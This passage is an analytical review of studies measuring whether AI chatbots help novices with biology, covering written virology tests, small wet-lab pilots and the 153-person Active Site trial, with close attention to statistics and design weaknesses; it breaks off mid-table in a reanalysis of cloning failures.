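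Participants also had trouble judging the models' answers and which kinds of help were most useful. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who checks a model's answer can catch a real error but can also reject a correct answer, and participants had little knowledge of these questions with which to tell the difference. They most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% named error detection. Yet correction of major errors rose sharply with LLM access, while independent explanation did not, so the researchers thought error correction may account for more of the improvement.

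### What the gap says about elicitation

The trial understates how much these models could have helped novices who used them better. This matters for a warning because people can learn to use existing models better. In the simple model above, novices who keep their habits but switch from o3 to GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, raise their score from 28% to about 32%. Novices who keep o3 but always copy its answer raise their score to 44%. By this rough estimate, better use of the old model would have added more than three times as much as a year of progress in the models. Scale AI draws the more general conclusion that risk depends on how people use models as well as on what the models can do.

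The models' own scores do not show how well novices will soon perform in a laboratory. On the written test, a novice can paste an expert's question into a model, which takes little skill, but someone whose experiment has failed must work out what to ask. Novices could therefore match the models' scores on the written test by learning to trust the answers, yet be no better at asking for help in the laboratory, where the Active Site trial found no significant uplift on its main outcome.

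Newer models have made this difference more important. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the human pathogen test and 56.2% on the molecular biology test, both far above anything the novices achieved. If researchers repeated the trial today and participants copied the questions into the model, the results would mostly reproduce the model's own scores, which anyone can get quickly without a trial. Researchers would learn more if participants had to write the questions themselves from photographs, notes and a vague sense that something had gone wrong.

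### Weak points in the design

Most of the trial's data comes from written questions, all answered by the same ten people. According to the study plan, they gave nearly 400 answers, or about 40 each. Asking more questions makes the estimate for these ten people more precise, but doesn't show how much other novices would differ. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and all ten had two months of practice. They were new to biology but probably not to using AI, which makes it more surprising that they fell so far short of the models.

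Alternating between the two conditions kept differences in talent from biasing the comparison, but it also meant that participants working without AI knew which tool they were missing. Many wrote in their notes how much faster an LLM would have been, partly because the researchers asked them about it. If they tried less hard without AI, the trial overstates uplift. Participants might score close to guessing because the questions were far too hard for them or because they had given up. But what they learned from the models on one day could have helped them work without AI on the next, which would make the trial understate uplift.

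Pay did little to encourage effort. The researchers paid $28 an hour for the written tasks and $50 for the coding tasks, and most of the people who did the written tasks were in-person staff who got no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that these people had little reason to use an LLM when they weren't supposed to. This is fair, and the researchers also logged every use of the models on their own platform. But people who earn the same for a wrong answer also have little reason to persist with a hard question, and someone with a strong motive might get much further in either arm.

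The paper doesn't report how many people dropped out. This probably matters little for the written questions, where the same ten people supplied both sets of answers. It could matter more for the coding tasks, where each person was in only one arm. If people who got stuck without AI were the most likely to leave, the internet arm would look better than it should. This might have contributed to the two arms' similar results on Long-Form Virology, though nothing in the paper shows that it did.

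None of these problems could easily produce a gap as wide as the one on the VCT or the DNA-fragment task, so it's reasonable to accept that LLMs gave novices a large advantage on computer-based tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It also describes a case that neither this trial nor Active Site's covers, in which a novice plans the work with AI and trained staff or automated equipment carry it out. The novice's manual skill would then matter much less, and results like these would be more relevant. But the plan would still have to be right, and novices are poor judges of that. Participants with LLMs averaged only about 45% on answers they said they were 100% confident in.

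## The first small hands-on studies

Few researchers had tested novices in hands-on lab work before the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier studies as either short or limited to ten people at most. They cite three sources, from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Anthropic and the UK government. Only the Los Alamos researchers published a result for each participant.

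### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees and randomly assigned five to each arm. The LLM arm had the internet and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. The task was to genetically modify common laboratory bacteria so that they made a precursor of insulin. It took about three days, and each day's work depended on the day before. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment and kept participants apart so that they couldn't copy each other. A chemical analysis then showed whether the bacteria had made the protein.

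On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished all three days, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Almost everyone got through the first day, and everyone who reached the third day completed it. The groups differed mainly on the second day, when three of five people with o1 succeeded and one of four with only the internet did.

Participants who failed could try again, and the gap narrowed when they did.

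| Outcome | LLM arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished on the first attempt, protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished within two attempts, protein confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

(The paper mentions only one extra success in the internet arm on the second attempt, but the individual results show two, which fits its total of three.)

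Commentators usually quote the first row, but the paper's methods section defines success as detection of the protein. The analysis detected no protein for two people who finished the work, one in each arm. The risk ratio for the same ten people ranges from 1.3 to 3, depending on the outcome chosen.

An expert also offered participants help when they were stuck, for example with writing another prompt, and those who could go no further got brief guidance before their second attempt. The second attempts therefore show what novices can do with some coaching. Four people in the internet arm needed a second attempt, compared with two in the LLM arm, so the coaching may have helped the internet arm more and hidden part of o1's benefit.

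Romero-Severson and colleagues call their study a pilot with too few participants for statistically significant results, and describe the results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring". They also think the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most volunteers without AI could complete it, but they add that the expert help makes this uncertain.

The laboratory's own publicity was less guarded than the paper. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a newsletter item published five months before the paper, the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The item omits the internet arm and describes participants learning to produce and purify insulin, although the study only checked for the precursor. OpenAI provided the models and technical advice, and the laboratory's internal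 research programme paid for the work.

### What ten people can and cannot show

Take the most favourable result, 3 of 5 against 1 of 5. The risk ratio is 60% / 20% = 3, and the usual formula for its 95% confidence interval is

ln 3 ± 1.96 × √(1/3 − 1/5 + 1/1 − 1/5)

Converted back to a ratio, the interval runs from 0.45 to 20. The formula is unreliable for such small counts, and the Koopman method, which Hong and colleagues used in their own trial, gives a narrower interval of about 0.6 to 18. The result is therefore compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chance of success by two-fifths, leaving it unchanged, or multiplying it many times over. The gain is 40 percentage points, with an interval from −16 to +73.

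Luck could easily have produced the gap. If four of the ten people would have succeeded on the first attempt in either arm, there are 210 ways to choose those four, and 55 of them put at least three in the LLM arm. Random assignment alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour 26% of the time. With five people in each arm, the difference passes the usual test for significance only if the LLM arm has at least four more successes than the internet arm. Even if o1 tripled the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in seven.

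Feasibility is much easier to establish, because a single success is enough. The pilot shows that at least some people who have never worked in a wet lab can carry out a three-day genetic modification with a chatbot's help, and that at least some can do it without one. It also shows that researchers can run such a trial safely and check the outcome objectively.

Small groups are also good at exposing faults in a method. A problem that affects one person in three has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a group of five. In early sessions at Los Alamos, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and vision features, which the researchers expected to suit beginners better than text. Most volunteers found it distracting and went back to written instructions. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed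 to solve this, but its replies were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats these failures as more important than the success rates, because a confident mistake at the bench can waste hours and may lead a beginner to improvise unsafely. This is a good reason to watch participants closely. But a few such mistakes don't show how common they are or how much they reduce the success rate, and a later model may not make them.

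Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing. They say that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record the number and kind of mistakes people make at each step. Instead of a power calculation, they use a rule of thumb to set the size of the LLM arm, which is one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people.

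In a trial of 100 people, an outcome that happens to one person in a hundred has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. The rule therefore helps with finding rare successes, but not with deciding whether AI caused them. Differences between people are a weak reason to abandon testing, because random assignment balances them across groups if the groups are large enough. Every trial should keep detailed records of mistakes, which would explain its result. But a warning that untrained people have gained a new ability depends on how many of them succeed, and measuring that requires a larger trial.

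Their advice on choosing tasks has a drawback too. They suggest limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples so that the internet arm doesn't succeed too often. These obstacles resemble real difficulties, but the researchers' choice of obstacles partly determines how much uplift they find. Uplift will look larger if they pick problems that chatbots diagnose well than if they pick problems of manual skill.

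Their proposal for keeping up with new models is more convincing. A bench trial takes weeks to months, so nobody can repeat one for every release. They would run a few large trials, find the moments when AI helped or misled people, and turn those moments into video, audio and text tests that researchers could quickly give each new model.

### Anthropic's eight participants

Anthropic ran an even smaller bench pilot in 2024 and described it in one paragraph of *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift and noted that everyone, including the people without Claude, did "surprisingly well" on all the tasks. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many have suggested, but stressed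 that the study was very small and the procedures fairly simple.

It did not publish the number of people in each arm, their previous experience, the tasks, the scoring or any success rates. Without these, nobody can calculate an interval for the effect. Both arms also performed well, which left AI little room to help, so the lack of uplift is uninformative.

The finding about tacit knowledge is better supported, even with eight people. If all eight had succeeded at a task, for example, a true success rate below 69% would be hard to believe, since it would produce that result less than one time in twenty. The Los Alamos pilot also supports the finding, since three of five people in the internet arm finished within two attempts, although they had some coaching. Both pilots therefore support Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up basic manual skills quickly. They provide much weaker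 evidence about whether a beginner can complete a long series of harder tasks, where one contaminated dish can undo weeks of work.

The two pilots' findings on uplift are compatible, even though o1's users came out ahead and Claude's did not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks mixed, and studies this small would give mixed results even if AI always helped. If AI doubled the success rate from 30% to 60%, an LLM arm of five people would still tie with or do worse than a control arm of five about one time in four.

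Anthropic reports much clearer uplift in separate trials of written plans. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the drafts. People using Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than people with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical errors. Participants did no laboratory work, and Anthropic calls the trials imperfect proxies for a real attempt.

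The bench pilot used a 2024 version of Claude and easy tasks, while the written trials used much newer models on a hard task, so the two results don't show that AI helps with planning but not with bench work. Anthropic responded to its pilot by co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, which became one of the funders of the Active Site trial.

### The UK AI Security Institute's novices

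Hong and colleagues cite their third source as "D'Cruz 2025", which their reference list shows is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, published the report on 18 December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report's main findings about novices concern a written task and work at the bench, with far more detail on the written task.

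In the written task, non-experts drafted protocols for viral recovery (recreating a virus). Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The institute does not give either group's success rate, so this odds ratio could mean a rise from 2% to 9% or from 50% to 82%.

It doesn't give the number of participants either, but the interval is far too narrow for a study of ten people. If each person wrote one protocol and the institute used the standard calculation, it must have collected at least about 260 protocols. This is probably solid evidence that AI helps people write better protocols.

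The institute doesn't claim that the novices carried out the protocols they wrote, so it's unclear whether they could have. It scores protocols on a ten-point scale, on which anything below five lacks an essential component. It then had selected protocols tried in a laboratory to check the scores.

News coverage lost this distinction. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol, and that the institute had "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab". The fivefold figure refers to odds, not probability. The second claim and the headline could easily lead readers to think novices had recreated a virus in the lab.

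The UK AI Security Institute reports only two findings about actual bench work from its in-house studies. Novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM's help, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute does not name the tasks or give the number of participants, their success rate, how much experience they were allowed to have, or any result for people without AI. "Can succeed" would be true even if only one person in fifty had managed it. If the tasks were as hard as the institute says, the result would be evidence that novices with an LLM can do harder work than the fairly easy tasks in the two pilots, but it would not be evidence of uplift.

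The link between use and success is also hard to interpret. The model's advice may have helped, but persistent people probably ask more questions and would do better anyway, and people whose experiments are going well reach more steps to ask about. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture.

The institute has also tested models alone on questions that combine text with photographs, about problems a novice would meet at the bench, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. The models gave far worse advice than a PhD student until mid-2025, when one outperformed the experts for the first time. The volunteers at Los Alamos who looked for a red button might therefore get better help today, provided they photographed the right part of the machine. The institute says it aims to publish more from its studies of people at the bench.

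## The 2025 Active Site trial: 153 novices in a laboratory

The pilots at Los Alamos and Anthropic were too small to distinguish an effect of AI from chance. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a larger trial, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The trial was still too small for its main question, but it answered some others fairly well.

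### Goals without instructions

Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the LLM arm and 76 to the internet arm. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours), or about four weeks of full-time work.

The trial had five tasks. The warm-up was micropipetting, which means handling very small volumes of liquid accurately. The core sequence consisted of cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The last task was RNA quantification, which means measuring how much RNA, a genetic molecule, a sample contains.

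The materials were harmless, and those for one task were biologically unrelated to those for the next, so nobody could combine the tasks into a single process. The virus cannot reproduce by itself. It is generally considered simpler to make than influenza, according to Active Site's own summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

Participants were given a goal for each task but no written procedures, and their only training on the equipment covered safety. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody told them what had gone wrong. The trial therefore tested planning and troubleshooting as well as manual skill.

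Participants could mostly choose what to work on. They had to start with pipetting, and could move on once they reached an acceptable standard or after ten days. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. RNA quantification opened at session 23, with less than half of the trial left.

Participants in the LLM arm could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so those filters could not have caused a poor result. The researchers added new models as the companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived only 15 days before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before.

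Both arms could search the web, watch YouTube and read discussion forums, but they couldn't post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs.

An independent statistician assigned participants to arms using a public source of random numbers, so nobody could secretly rerun the assignment. Participants used pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", which kept the people scoring the samples from learning who was in which arm. The researchers also wrote their analysis code before they learned the assignments.

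### Nine people completed the core sequence

Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The P value is 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, random assignment would still put at least four of the nine successes in the LLM arm about 76% of the time. The test is one-sided, so it could show that AI helped novices but not that it hindered them. Hong and colleagues chose it in advance because they wanted to know whether AI helps.

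The trial found no significant difference between the arms, but the confidence interval includes both AI help that cuts success by three-quarters and AI help that multiplies it by 2.6. Four of the nine successes were in the LLM arm. If AI has no effect, about half of the successes should be there, and exactly four would be there 24% of the time. If AI doubles the success rate, about two-thirds should be there, and the chance of exactly four is 10%. If AI triples it, the chance is 4%. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence against a tripling but only weak evidence against a doubling.

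The trial is more informative about absolute rates. The 95% interval for the LLM arm's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. Whatever help the mid-2025 models gave, most novices who used them were still far from completing three laboratory tasks in eight weeks. But about one in 17 participants completed the sequence, and more than half of those who did had no access to AI.

### Why the trial was likely to miss a real effect

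Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial from simulations based on pilot work. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete the core sequence. If those figures had been right, about 75 people in each arm would have given a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them.

| Outcome | Internet arm, assumed | Internet arm, actual | LLM arm, assumed | LLM arm, actual |
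|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| Core sequence | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners were about right on cell culture without AI, but far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They had also expected AI to help most with cloning, which was the only one of the five tasks where the LLM arm did worse. Experts and forecasters in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* were also too optimistic, expecting 12% and 27% for the core sequence.

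With so few successes, the trial had much less power than its designers intended. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%. So the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate from AI.

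With five successes in the internet arm, the LLM arm would have needed at least 13 for a significant result, a risk ratio of about 2.6. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed about 350 people in each arm by the usual formula, more than four times as many as they had.

The trial is still informative about the effect its designers expected, which was that AI would add 21.6 percentage points. The actual difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, all of it well below their figure. It is reasonable to conclude that the models didn't have the very large effect on the core sequence that many people had feared, though they may have had a smaller one.

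A larger sample, more time, or somewhat easier tasks would have produced more successes and a more precise comparison. But success at easier tasks would be weaker evidence that novices can do the difficult work that people are worried about. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials and larger pilots.

### Results on the separate tasks

The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants.

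| Task | LLM arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 of 77 (81.8%) | 59 of 76 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
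| RNA quantification | 8 of 77 (10.4%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

(Most of the counts come from combining the paper's ratios with the rounded percentages that Active Site published.)

Cell culture provides the best evidence that AI helped. The LLM arm's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than the internet arm's. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap grew to 17.2 points (79.7% versus 62.5%), and the P value fell to 0.025.

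That figure deserves some caution. The smaller group leaves out 25 people, 21 of whom had failed at cell culture. They came almost equally from both arms, so leaving them out raised both success rates without adding any successes. The test is also one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without making the significance threshold stricter to compensate. They argue that each task measures a different skill, so an adjustment would be too cautious. That argument is fair for a reader interested in cell culture in particular, but less so for one looking for uplift on any of the tasks.

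The LLM arm was also quicker at cell culture, averaging 33 days to success against 39 in the internet arm. The interval for the six-day difference runs from about one day to eleven. These averages cover everyone in each arm and in effect count anyone who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days. Part of the difference therefore reflects more people succeeding with LLMs, not greater speed among those who did. *From Protocol to Pipette* isn't quite right, then, to describe participants with LLMs as succeeding six days faster. Successful LLM users did need fewer attempts, though, with a median of three instead of four.

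More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture using videos, web pages and repeated attempts. Experts had regarded cell culture as a skill that people learn from a mentor, because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues say the success rate was much higher than anticipated, although their own planning figure had been 53%. The result supports the view of Jia and colleagues that beginners can pick up basic manual skills within weeks.

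Much of the LLM arm's apparent help with virus production may have been help with cell culture, which participants had to complete before they could attempt to produce the virus. In the LLM arm, 53 people qualified, compared with 42 in the internet arm. Of those who qualified, 26% in the LLM arm and 21% in the internet arm produced the virus, which cuts the risk ratio from 1.54 to about 1.23. This comparison is no longer properly random, since it includes only people who had already passed another task. The help with cell culture also gave the LLM arm more time for later tasks.

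The LLM arm did better on most tasks but finished slightly behind on the core sequence because of cloning. Anyone who produced the virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so cloning was the only core task left. Five of the nine people who produced the virus in the internet arm also completed the cloning, compared with four of fourteen in the LLM arm. Ten people in the LLM arm therefore missed the main outcome because of cloning alone, compared with four in the internet arm.

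Active Site explains the low completion rate by noting that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. This is true only if success at one task says nothing about success at another. If cloning and virus production had been unrelated, about two people in each arm would have completed both:

14 × 12 / 77 ≈ 2.2 in the LLM arm

9 × 14 / 76 ≈ 1.7 in the internet arm

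The actual figures were four and five. The same people tended to succeed at both tasks, which an average success rate does not show. A small number of able or persistent people may be capable of much more than a typical novice, with or without AI.

### How far people got before they failed

When most people fail, a pass-or-fail measure is crude because someone who gives up on the first day gets the same result as someone who falls just short in the last week. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got.

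At 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final completion of cloning, a larger share of the LLM arm than of the other arm reached the step. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 steps.) These steps aren't separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a lead at the start tends to carry through to the end. The 22 comparisons are closer to four, one for each task, so the result is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, which would almost never happen by chance.

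A second analysis avoids this problem by using only the furthest point each person reached. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to LLMs helped people get further. The evidence is moderate on each task and favors LLM access on all four, including cloning.

Some of the early steps demand very little. Participants complete the first by reporting that they have started, and a later one by requesting materials, right or wrong. More people in the LLM arm started tasks, and in the cloning task they also made their first request sooner. But they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet arm. AI seems to have made it easier to begin, which helps a person who would otherwise never try, but starting sooner with the wrong materials doesn't bring anyone closer to a result.

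### Pooling the five tasks

The core sequence produced nine successes, and all five tasks together produced 279. Hong and colleagues used the 279 successes in a further analysis, which they devised after the main results proved too sparse to conclude much from.

Adding up the successes across tasks gives 39% for the LLM arm and 34% for the internet arm, a ratio of 1.15. That ratio is misleading because easy tasks such as pipetting leave little room for a high one. Odds are a better basis for combining tasks of different difficulty. If AI multiplied the odds of success by 1.5 on every task, the risk ratio would be 1.08 on a task that 78% of people can do without AI and 1.43 on one that 10% can do.

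The odds ratios for the five tasks, in the order of the table above, are about 1.3, 1.8, 0.8, 1.7 and 1.6. Each is very uncertain by itself, but four of the five are close together. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which tasks differ in difficulty, participants differ in skill, and the effect of AI varies somewhat between tasks. The model also assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so it moves each task's estimate towards the average of the others, and moves it further when the estimate is based on few successes. This method, called partial pooling, reduces the influence of luck on any one task's estimate without assuming that AI helps equally with all of them.

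In the model, AI help multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. (The interval for the core sequence also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that it makes no difference or lowers the success rate.

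The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It is above 1 even though fewer people in the LLM arm completed the sequence, because the statistical model gives more weight to the general pattern across tasks than to a difference of one person.

This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but it depends on more assumptions than the simple counts do. More than three-quarters of the 279 successes came from pipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks. The model's estimates for hard tasks therefore assume that AI's effects on easy and hard work are related, and the cloning result gives some reason to doubt that. Five tasks are also very few for judging how much the effect varies between tasks. Hong and colleagues tried other versions of the model and got similar overall estimates, though the estimates for separate tasks changed.

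Some descriptions of the figure are also inaccurate. *From Protocol to Pipette* presents the 1.4 as an improvement in step-by-step advancement, but it refers to completing a whole task. Hong and colleagues say that the upper end of the interval probably rules out average effects above 2.6 on one task. A project that needs several tasks could have a higher ratio. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of

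1.42³ ≈ 2.9

The trial's core sequence shows no sign of modest gains on each task adding up to a larger one, since the LLM arm lost ground in cloning. But they could still add up over a long project.

### How participants used the models

Participants in the LLM arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes in a four-hour session, so most were clearly using the models. But use varied very widely. Over the eight weeks, one participant used 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), while others used almost none. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of total use, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%.

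Four in ten participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the researchers could only count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models. In METR's post on the trial, Righetti cites the missing images as an example of how slowly people may learn to make the best use of AI. He adds that nobody yet knows whether more images would have helped.

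Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that a demonstration may teach things like sterile technique better than text does. But the comparison slightly disadvantages LLMs, because participants could choose among several of them, which split the votes for AI, while YouTube had no close rival. The LLM arm also did comparatively well at cell culture, where demonstration should matter most, and worse at cloning, where much of the difficulty lies in working out on a screen what to use. One would expect the opposite if AI's main weakness were that it can't demonstrate hand movements. Rodriguez and colleagues, who later read the transcripts, put more of the blame on wrong advice.

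Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without LLMs became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with LLMs became less convinced that theirs helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the LLM users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work. These shifts suggest that people who haven't relied on a model in the laboratory may overestimate how much it would help them.

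Heavier AI use didn't reliably predict success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check. Each standard deviation of additional use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, but with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73. For uploaded images, the odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.52. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use produces better results.

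The conclusion about heavier use is stronger than the data support, because an interval that reaches 2.73 is compatible with a large benefit. A real benefit might also not show up because people who are stuck ask more questions.

Ability was more clearly associated with success: each additional standard deviation on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with nearly twice the odds of success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.91). Previous experience with biology or LLMs had no detectable effect, perhaps in the case of biology because nearly all participants had very little. The researchers also found no group that AI helped much more than others, but the trial was too small to detect even the overall effect reliably, so it had little chance of detecting differences between groups.

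### How far the result applies outside the trial

The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the results don't show whether AI would help someone obtain them. In a real project, a poor result at one stage can spoil the next. The trial's tasks were separate, so a participant who had made mistakes earlier could still start virus production with good materials from the organisers. The researchers had also simplified the cloning task in particular.

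Because participants could choose which tasks to work on, the results for individual tasks are harder to interpret. A low success rate might mean that a task was difficult, that people put it off, or that they ran out of time. RNA quantification had the fewest successes in both arms, but it also opened last. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. The overall comparison between the arms is still sound, because the same rules applied to both.

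The researchers also lowered some of the standards. On the second day, they introduced an easier standard for moving on because few participants could pipette accurately enough. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied too little of some materials for participants to reach it. They matched the new mark to what their own staff could achieve, and did so before they knew who was in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either arm.

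Even an honest change to the pass mark can affect the result by chance, however. Ten people in each arm reached the intermediate milestone for virus production, which measured something different from the final outcome. On the final outcome, with its lower pass mark, the LLM arm led by 14 to 9, so more of its members "succeeded" than reached the milestone. The paper doesn't report how many would have passed under the original mark, so the lead in virus production could depend partly on where the researchers set the pass mark.

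About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from fields related to biology. Those who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. They were still novices in the laboratory, since 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. But they were probably quicker to learn than most people with so little experience, which may have raised the success rate in both arms. It is unclear whether their ability made AI look more or less useful, because able students may write better prompts and spot more errors but may also need less help.

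The participants' motives also differed from an attacker's. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and 25 of them left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis included them and counted any task they hadn't finished as a failure. That is the right way to keep the two arms comparable, but it makes the success rates lower than they would be among people determined to continue. The rules against studying at home and asking for help also lowered the success rates.

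Participants in the internet arm probably made little use of AI. Four of the 76 admitted to using an AI tool, two of them only once, and another seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change the conclusions. Participants may have under-reported their use, in which case the trial's estimate of uplift would be too low, but blocks on the study's devices prevented them from using AI models in the laboratory.

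The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies have an interest in low estimates of risk. The forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. Blinding and pre-registration make it hard to steer a result, and the published code lets others repeat the analysis. The funding is therefore more a reason to want a second trial by a different group than a reason to distrust this one.

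Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They measured what an average participant achieved with general-purpose chatbots after four hours of training in using them. Specialised biology software, better interfaces, more practice or better models could all increase the benefit. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the newest model its participants had used was six months old, and they had been able to use it only for the last few days of the trial.

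## Why high test scores did not become laboratory success

OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the experts who took the Virology Capabilities Test, and novices with LLMs had about four times the odds of a correct answer on computer-based tasks. But when the Active Site trial gave novices many of the same models, slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it. Some commentators took this to confirm that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't supply. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

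If lack of practice was the obstacle, better models will help only slowly, but if it was bad advice, a novice with a newer model may already do much better. On 6 November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published an attempt to distinguish the two explanations. They rebuilt the participants' timelines from the trial's data and read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

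### Where the cloning attempts failed

The reanalysis looks closely at molecular cloning, the only task in which the LLM arm did worse. Participants had to make two DNA constructs. Before starting bench work, they had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock of candidates and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices can be made on a computer, without manual skill, so Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model with enough context to get them right. A wrong choice made later success impossible, and the notebooks showed what each participant had used.

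In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to make both constructs. By those figures, 44 people had the right materials and still failed to make both constructs, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill.

The original coding counted a request as correct even when the correct pieces were only some of the candidates requested. Many participants had asked for several candidates at once, so the coding measured whether they had the right materials but was weak evidence of whether they knew which to use.

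Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded what each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. By this measure, 27 people had the wrong selection, including the four already counted in the original analysis. Another four had the right selection but an unsuitable method.

| Stage of the cloning task (LLM arm) | People | Share of the previous stage |
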